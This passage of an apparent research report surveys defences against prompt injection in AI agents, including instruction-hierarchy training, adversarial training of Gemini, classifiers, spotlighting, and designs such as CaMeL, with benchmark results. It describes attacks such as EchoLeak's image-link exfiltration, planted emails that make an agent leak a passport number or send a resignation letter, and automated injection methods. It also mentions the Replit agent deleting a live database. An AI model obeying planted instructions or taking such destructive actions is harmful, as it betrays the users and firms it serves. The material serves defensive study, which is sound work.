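Exfiltration through tool invocation does not belong in the last row, because Copilot did not call a tool to send anything. It wrote an answer, and the browser made the request while displaying it. A firm that reviewed only its agents' tools would therefore have found no outbound channel in Copilot.

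MITRE uses such mappings to find "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers depend on. It did this in February 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). EchoLeak and the Gemini flaw can be compared in the same way. The two attacks sent data out through different channels, and the step they most clearly share is prompt injection, which nobody knows how to block reliably.

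ATLAS does not cover the Replit deletion, because MITRE defines data destruction as something adversaries do and no adversary was involved in Lemkin's case. A firm that used ATLAS as its only checklist could leave a coding agent with write access to its live database and find nothing wrong.

### The May 2025 sheet on AI data security

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies reason that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the logic. They then describe three areas of risk.

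The data supply chain is the route by which outside data reaches a model. Some training datasets are lists of links to images on other people's websites. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the linked address. The agencies report that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that developers download a copy containing the false text. By one estimate, they could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies recommend using cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the data, to check whether it has changed since it was listed.

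The agencies' category of maliciously modified data includes deliberate poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to details of its training data. It also includes missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates, all of which can occur without malicious intent.

Data drift is a gradual change in the data a working system receives, which makes the model less accurate. For example, a supplier might switch from miles to kilometres. The agencies advise operators to monitor inputs and outputs. They suggest that slow changes probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. One planted email among thousands of ordinary ones would not show up as either a slow or an abrupt change.

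The agencies also recommend ten general practices, but most of them would do little to stop the firm's mail assistant from sending the price list to a stranger who emailed and asked for it.

| Recommended practice | Effect on the price-list attack |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Little: a mailbox has to accept strangers' mail, though good records would help an investigation |
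| Verify that data has not changed in storage or transit | None: the email arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it |
| Use digital signatures to authenticate revisions | None: the attacker does not revise any existing data |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Little: the assistant already works inside it with a valid login |
| Classify data and control access | Substantial, if the assistant's login cannot open the price list |
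| Encrypt data | None: the system decrypts files for an authorised login |
| Use certified secure storage | None, for the same reason |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking sensitive details | Some, but an assistant that answers questions about prices needs the real ones |
| Erase drives securely before reuse or disposal | None |
| Carry out regular risk assessments | Depends on whether the assessors think of prompt injection |

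In the practice on access control, the agencies say that organisations should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. This advice may suit agents better than the agencies intended. If an assistant has read a confidential price list, everything it writes afterwards would count as confidential, and a mail server that enforced the classification would block it from leaving the organisation, whether or not anyone had recognised the attack. The rule would also block a good deal of legitimate mail, since an assistant that has read one confidential document could no longer write to a customer without some way of lowering the classification.

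The sheet therefore partly covers data leakage. Its guidance is strong on protecting stored data from people without a login, but much weaker on cases where an authorised agent hands the data over. Its access controls also address one aspect of excessive agency, the permission to open files, but the practices do not cover which functions an agent should have or when it should ask for confirmation. Neither the three risk areas nor the ten practices include prompt injection. The most closely related threat they cover is poisoning, which changes what a model learns in training, whereas an injected email works on a model that has learned what its developer intended. Government guidance written specifically for agents followed in May 2026.

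## The view that models can be trained to resist planted instructions

A firm can change its mail assistant's logins and tools, but usually not the underlying model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control their own models and train them to ignore planted instructions and continue with the user's task. They accept that some attacks will still succeed, but argue that training can make successful attacks rare and difficult enough for agents to be worth using, provided there are other safeguards.

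### The developers' case

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes injection as social engineering, the kind of manipulation used in phishing emails. Firms employ people even though people also fall for such tricks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes hear false stories from customers. The employer gives the worker rules and also caps the refunds. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person could, but adds that this will not always be feasible or affordable. It also reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets already fail, because safety training leads the model to refuse.

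On this view, a defence does not have to stop every attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets the goal of making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The news site The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with fraud misleading. One important difference is scale, because a text that works on a model may work against every customer who uses it, while a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

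The developers also want to keep agents useful. A firm could forbid its assistant to send anything after reading a stranger's email, but then the assistant could not reply to new customers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) considered a similarly blunt rule, under which the model itself would never follow instructions from less trusted sources. They rejected it because it would greatly damage the model's ability to follow instructions. A model that could reliably tell harmful instructions from harmless ones would need neither restriction.

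Some injections also involve no forbidden action. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, point out that rules about an agent's actions do little against an injection that puts misinformation or a phishing link into an email summary. The supplier's false bank details are an example, since the firm's assistant is supposed to write summaries. Training the model to resist planted instructions could help here, but it would help less if the email simply stated the false details, because there would be no instruction to ignore.

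### Ranking instructions by source

Tags can show a model which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model still has to learn what to do when these sources disagree. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. One kind taught it to follow harmless instructions. For instance, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", gave the pieces different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.

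"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore injections. The researchers took examples of a model browsing the web and had another model insert instructions into the search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instructions. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types that were not in the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

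Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction it found in a web page or tool result. But employees sometimes want it to follow such instructions, for instance when they ask it to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark that text as trusted.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a later version of OpenAI's training. The ranking runs from system messages, which come from OpenAI, through the developer and the user to tools. They define it as a way of narrowing down the possible replies. Let B₀ be every reply the model could give, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting down from the most trusted. Then:

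- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

Each source can therefore narrow the choice but cannot overrule a source above it. Taken literally, this rule would not protect the firm's price list. The employee's request to summarise the new mail does not conflict with the stranger's instruction to send them the price list, because the assistant can do both. The assistant would follow the stranger's instruction unless a more trusted source had ruled it out. The ranking needs a further principle, such as Wallace and colleagues' assumption that text from tools has no authority to set tasks.

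Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring replies more likely. Each exercise has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as "never reveal a PIN", and a blank for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model fills the blank, tests its message on GPT-5-Mini and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final version several times, and a short program scores the answers. Some exercises contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini fails these if it refuses.

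OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that the exercises are simple because a model might obey the right source but still fail if the instructions were too complicated for it to carry out.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. The testers could refine their attacks as they went, and they succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. The model was doing things like guarding a PIN, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent with access to a mailbox. In OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks were fixed in advance. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

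The retrained model did as well as before on difficult science and mathematics questions, but its chat quality slipped. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a model gives more weight to any text the software tags as privileged. Even correct labels may not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. Researchers are still developing the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), for example, takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs code to produce the response to each.

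### Training on successful attacks

In adversarial training, developers look for attacks that work on a model and then train the model on them. Guo and colleagues' exercises are a form of this. Developers also do it with complete agents, as OpenAI did for its web browser, Atlas, whose agent can click and type as the user would. OpenAI trained an attacking model that can test a draft injection in a simulator and read how the agent reasoned and acted in response. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

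The attacking model found injections that could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by December 2025.

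Anthropic trains its Claude models on simulated web content that contains injections, and rewards them for identifying the injections and refusing to comply. It also employs human testers because it has found that they consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks.

Adversarial training does not change the agent's tools or permissions, so a deploying organisation loses nothing if the model stays as capable as before. The developer does most of the work, since it has to keep finding attacks and retraining the model. Kang and colleagues write that it is often hard to understand why such training works. The training also cannot guarantee resistance to attacks unlike those in the training data, and nobody can list every possible attack.

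### Google's cycle of attack, training and retest

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind put Gemini through this process. The researchers wrote artificial conversations that contained a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contained an injection. An attack succeeded only if Gemini included the real secret in a call to the email or calendar function. The attacker knew neither the secret nor the conversation, so a single injection had to work in many conversations. The researchers scored each injection on 500 conversations that they had not used to develop it.

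Three automated methods wrote the injections:

- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) generates many variants and keeps those that bring Gemini's output closest to the desired function call.
- Actor-Critic uses one model to write the injection and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability of the desired call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.

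In every setting, at least one attack method succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers used successful injections to generate many thousands of new ones for training. To get examples of good responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the attack failed. They then used a classifier to help discard any that did not faithfully carry out the user's request. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the resulting examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar test shows how well the resistance carried over to a new tool.

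They then developed fresh attacks against the trained model. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Test | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
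| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on random tokens, but TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, still worked almost every time in the calendar test. About eight months later, Miggo published the calendar flaw it had found, in which Gemini leaked private details by a similar route. The cases differ because Shi and colleagues tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

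A set of injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested it only with these older attacks.

The researchers found no noticeable loss of ability from the training, and the trained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. They also found that greater ability does not by itself make a model safer. A model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack, because it may also follow the attacker's instructions better.

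In the calendar test, a simple warning helped more than training. The researchers added a warning, after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information. This cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. A real product could not always use such a warning, since a user may want the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against multi-step attacks.

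### Marking untrusted text

Marking changes the text that a model receives without changing the model. Shi and colleagues tested a version called spotlighting, in which the software inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The prompt tells the model not to trust instructions in text marked this way.

Spotlighting seems to work mainly by breaking up the words of an injection, so the model is less likely to treat them as commands. It adds only 100 to 200 tokens to a typical prompt. But Shi and colleagues expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word.

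In early tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting reduced the success rate of all three attack methods to 3% or less, although the model often returned an empty response. Spotlighting did much worse in the calendar test on Gemini 2.0, where Actor-Critic injections succeeded 18% of the time when written without regard to it and 82% of the time when developed against it. A firm therefore cannot assume that spotlighting will still work after its vendor updates the model.

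### Classifiers for inputs and actions

A classifier can examine the text an agent reads or the action it is about to take. Microsoft screened Copilot's incoming text, but the email used in the EchoLeak attack passed as ordinary work mail. OpenAI says such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that follows up on a supposed restructuring and tells the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In tests with one user request, the email worked half the time.

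Input classifiers can also raise false alarms. One that Shi and colleagues tested flagged 82% of emails without injections when used with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The emails were spam and the classifier was designed to detect unsafe content, so a classifier built to detect injections should do better.

The best defence in Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.0 was a classifier that was given the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the retrieved text. If an employee asks for a summary and the agent proposes to send an email, the classifier can flag the mismatch. Even injections developed against this classifier succeeded at most 3% of the time. It could fail when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, for example if an employee asks the agent to forward some emails and an injection changes the address. It might also block legitimate actions that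 look unrelated to the request, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Kang and colleagues instead have the model list the instructions it intends to follow, and trace each one to its source. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the software alerts the user or removes the passage and runs the model again. This avoids false alarms about instructions the model would have ignored anyway, such as a professor's homework instructions in an email. In one test with a web agent, the method reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 8.5%. It relies on the model listing those instructions accurately.

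Classifiers require extra computation, but they need not cause much delay because many can run alongside the main model. They may add less protection to a model that already resists attacks well. Guo and colleagues found that extra safeguards on their retrained model reduced its general ability more than they improved its resistance to fixed attacks. When people could adapt their attacks, though, a second check on each reply reduced the success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

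In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that combined known techniques. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, including better classifiers.

Anthropic still considers a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. If 100 attempts each had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since similar attacks tend to fail together, but an attacker who can keep sending emails has a higher than 1.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

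### The limits that developers acknowledge

None of the three developers recommends relying on training alone. Shi and colleagues call adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient" and want safeguards around the model as well. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it specific tasks. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it said that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". In July 2026, it still warned on its help page that Claude in Chrome "carries inherent risks" despite its classifiers.

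OpenAI has also added a safeguard to ChatGPT, called Safe Url, for cases in which the model follows an injected instruction. It is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

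## The view that the system must stay safe when the model is fooled

OpenAI's Safe Url check takes effect only after an injection has worked on the model. Some security researchers would design the whole agent on the assumption that planted instructions will eventually get past any model, however well trained. They therefore put the protection in ordinary software that controls what the model can read and do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that training and filters cannot give the same assurance. In his view, a defence that stops 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

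### The comparison with SQL injection

David C of the NCSC makes the case by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly 30 years. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The program pastes whatever the customer types into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the surname begins and ends. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now looks for orders where the surname is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets everyone's orders.

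A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database interprets the command. The program then sends the surname, which the database can only compare with the surnames on file. It searches for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

In both attacks, a program mixes its own instructions with a stranger's text. A database interprets the command and fills in the values as separate operations, so programmers can put a barrier between them, but a language model offers no place for one. David C says that detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking data are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

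This does not prove that injection is unfixable, and he claims only that it may never be fully fixed. Training clearly helps, since it roughly halved the success of attacks on Gemini. But nobody can check that a trained model will keep instructions and data apart for every possible text, whereas the structure of a parameterised query guarantees that separation.

David C worries that developers who think prompt injection is like SQL injection will look for a product that fixes it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He tells firms to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Even SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and years of data leaks passed before safer defaults made them rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as firms build AI into most of their applications.

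His alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what can happen when someone confuses it. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The firm's mail assistant would then lose access to the price list as soon as it opened a stranger's email. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed. He adds that if a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

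### Two models instead of one

A mail assistant that loses its privileges whenever it reads outside mail cannot do much. Willison (2023) proposed a way round this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the employee's request and can use the tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as $VAR1.

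If the employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model calls the mailbox tool. The controller fetches the email, saves it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and saves the summary as $VAR2, then displays it to the employee when the privileged model instructs it to. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that order, and it cannot delete anything.

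Willison's one exception lets the controller show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model if the answer comes from a fixed list of categories, because a category name cannot contain an instruction. He also wanted to ban outbound links and images wherever untrusted text might mix with private data. EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image address, became public two years later.

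He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output could also persuade the employee to copy private data into a malicious website.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich later found another weakness, which Willison describes in his 2025 article. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and if an attacker has planted instructions there, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan has not changed.

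### Labels for origin and secrecy

The two-model pattern keeps no record of where Bob's address came from. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, attaches such a record to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have influenced the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

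When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both gets the label

{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two examples:

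- **Consequential actions:** the agent may take an action such as a payment only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of action nor its details.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who may read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the software requires R ⊆ S.

The confidentiality rule limits the effect of injections but does not stop them. A stranger might still get the assistant to send an email, but the software would refuse to send the price list to anyone who had no right to read it.

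Any part of a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so once the model has read one outside email, the software has to label all later output as untrusted. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, therefore hides outside text in variables, as in Willison's pattern, but only when showing the model that text would make the label on the whole context stricter.

FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and pass the answer to the planning model. An attacker can make the answer false but cannot fit an instruction into a single "yes" or "no". A firm could then set a policy that allows this small amount of outside influence.

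### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues combined the two-model pattern with labels in CaMeL, which they published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose an employee asks the firm's mail assistant to find the supplier's latest email and tell the warehouse the delivery date. With CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before the assistant has read any mail. It might look like this:

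```
email = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
date  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email, answer=Date)
send_email(to="warehouse", body="Delivery is due on " + date)
```

CaMeL uses a restricted version of the programming language Python for this, because language models already write Python well. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

1. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside the firm. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, record the source of a value and who may read it.
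2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and accepts only a date in return. The date came from the email, so it gets the same label.
3. Before it sends anything, it checks the firm's policy. The policy might be that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The warehouse's address came from the employee's request, so the message goes out.

If the email also contains an order to send the price list to a stranger, the assistant does not carry it out, because the program has no line that searches the document store and nothing in the email can add one. This applies the idea of the parameterised query to the whole system, since the program fixes the commands in advance and outside text can only supply values.

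The policy check matters when outside text supplies something more dangerous than a date. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gives, that address is labelled untrusted, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to approve it. It would treat Bob's address the same way.

The design also improves privacy. The privileged model reads only the employee's request, so the company that runs it does not receive the firm's mail. The firm could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the mail.

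### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program, and that no value reaches a tool unless the policy permits a value with its labels. This holds even if the attacker controls every word the quarantined model writes, but the employee's request must contain no planted text, such as a paragraph pasted from a stranger's website. The labels, policies and interpreter must also be correct.

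A message can pass every check and still contain false information. The supplier's email might give a false date, or a planted instruction might make the quarantined model return one, and the assistant would send it to the warehouse. A date leaves an attacker little room to insert anything else, but if the employee asks for a summary, the attacker can fill it with false bank details. Costa and colleagues describe the same limit in their system, where a planted instruction could leave the user with an empty summary. A stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

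Some secrets can also leak through the agent's actions. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when stock is low, the supplier can infer from the email that stock is low, even if the text doesn't say so. Labels of this kind control what an agent writes but not what an observer can conclude from its behaviour. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover both, but it would essentially forbid every outward action after the agent had read anything secret.

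A mistake that no attacker caused can also pass the checks. If the privileged model misunderstands a request and writes a program that deletes the wrong folder, only a policy on deletion will stop it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no natural way to express a policy about a whole run, such as one that requires the agent to eventually take some action. Willison worries most that firms and users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who receive constant approval requests will start to accept them all.

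### Simpler designs

Many applications do not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, from very restrictive to fairly flexible. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

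| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the details of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
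| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Distort a value, such as a summary or an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort a value, within any policy on its use |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search, but not the wording of the answer directly |

The map-reduce design would suit the recruiter in David C's example. A separate model would score each CV, and ordinary software would rank the scores. An applicant could still raise their own score with a hidden instruction, just as they could by lying about their experience, but they could not instruct the system to reject everyone else.

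Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions such as deletion, so it applies to sabotage as well as theft. Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session, so it could research a topic on the web and then open internal systems once the software has turned off its outside communication.

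For a mail assistant, Meta's options include reading only mail from trusted senders and sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The second option is still risky if a firm treats all its employees as trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an injected message to ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert.

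Replit's agent would apparently have satisfied the Rule of Two when it deleted the database, since it does not seem to have processed untrustworthy input. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks involve simulated office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each security test combines a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker. The original attacks were fairly simple, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a trained model because CaMeL's main guarantee does not depend on how an attacker words an injection.

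Debenedetti worked on both CaMeL and the AgentDojo benchmark, which he and his colleagues say CaMeL "effectively solves". Other teams have since run CaMeL and confirmed that it is secure, but they found that it completed far fewer tasks.

| GPT-4o-mini agent in *AgentSys* | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
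| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |

These figures are from *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another, reports almost the same result for CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. With SecureClaw's own defence, the agent completed 59 tasks but was slightly less secure. Both teams had an interest in making their own defence look better than CaMeL, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, calls the loss in performance "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

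Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES help to explain where the losses come from. They tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a larger model, and sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to look at the data before deciding what to do. Against their undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded with policy checks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

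| Setting | No defence | Label checks alone | FIDES with label checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

In banking, much of the loss is intentional, because many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. Few travel tasks depend on the data in this way, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models can therefore recover some of the loss, but not the part from tasks in which outside text is supposed to decide what happens. A good deal of the loss behind CaMeL's poor result with GPT-4o-mini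 is probably recoverable.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested how much of CaMeL's security depends on its policies. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against an agent based on the model MiMo-v2.5 when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. A firm that installed CaMeL but left its policies too loose would therefore lose much of the protection.

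Two attacks also succeeded when the checks were off, in a category where the researchers had expected none. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the attacker could choose the agent's actions by putting instructions there.

CaMeL's designers had encountered a similar case in their own tests, where a document contained an instruction to make a payment, and they excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. Other systems also struggle with this case, and *The LLMbda Calculus* treats it as a general limit of information-flow control. If an employee lets a decision depend on a document's contents, a label can show that the document came from outside but not whether the employee would approve of those contents.

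### Whether such designs suit only predictable tasks

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fixed plan cannot be enough for a general-purpose agent. When an agent repairs software, for example, each change affects what fails next, so nobody can write out the steps in advance. *Kaer* (2026) adds that a plan written to cover every possibility becomes too complex to check, or so permissive that it allows injections again.

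Websites are especially difficult for such designs. CaMeL's program can name its tools because the firm knows what each one does. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers had applied these designs only to small, well-defined sets of actions. A browser agent has no such set, since the same click might open a menu on one page and place an order on another.

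The benchmark may also hide the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing tests because an agent can look secure by sticking to its first plan and lose no marks for ignoring every outside instruction. Real work includes helpful outside instructions, such as a supplier's note that orders must now go through a new form.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept much of this. They think general-purpose agents based on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend that firms build agents for particular applications. For a mail and calendar assistant, they think the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues' figure of 5% for the workspace tasks supports this, although those tasks come from AgentDojo and a real office may be less orderly. The figure of more than 40% for banking and Slack suggests that this dependence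 varies a lot between jobs.

Supporters also argue that the number of completed tasks is the wrong measure if a person has to approve every step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), from Microsoft, describes an agent that needs less human approval because it takes the labels into account when planning. In the paper's tests, the agent was more autonomous on the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks without completing fewer tasks.

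Several teams tried in 2026 to make the designs more flexible. *Kaer* lets an agent revise its plan when something fails, but the planner is told the cause only as a choice from a fixed list. An attacker could therefore report a false cause, but couldn't write a message to the planner. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes Willison's rule that a model that reads outside text must have no tools, by letting sub-agents keep the tools their labels still permit.

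*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the two-model pattern to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes one plan in advance, with branches for the different things the agent might find. The larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their usual performance when they had five attempts at each task. The branches also create a new risk, because an attacker may be able to choose which steps run without adding any to the plan. For example, if the firm's assistant plans to tell the warehouse if the supplier has confirmed and to cancel the order if not, a planted line that makes the confirmation look missing could get the order cancelled.

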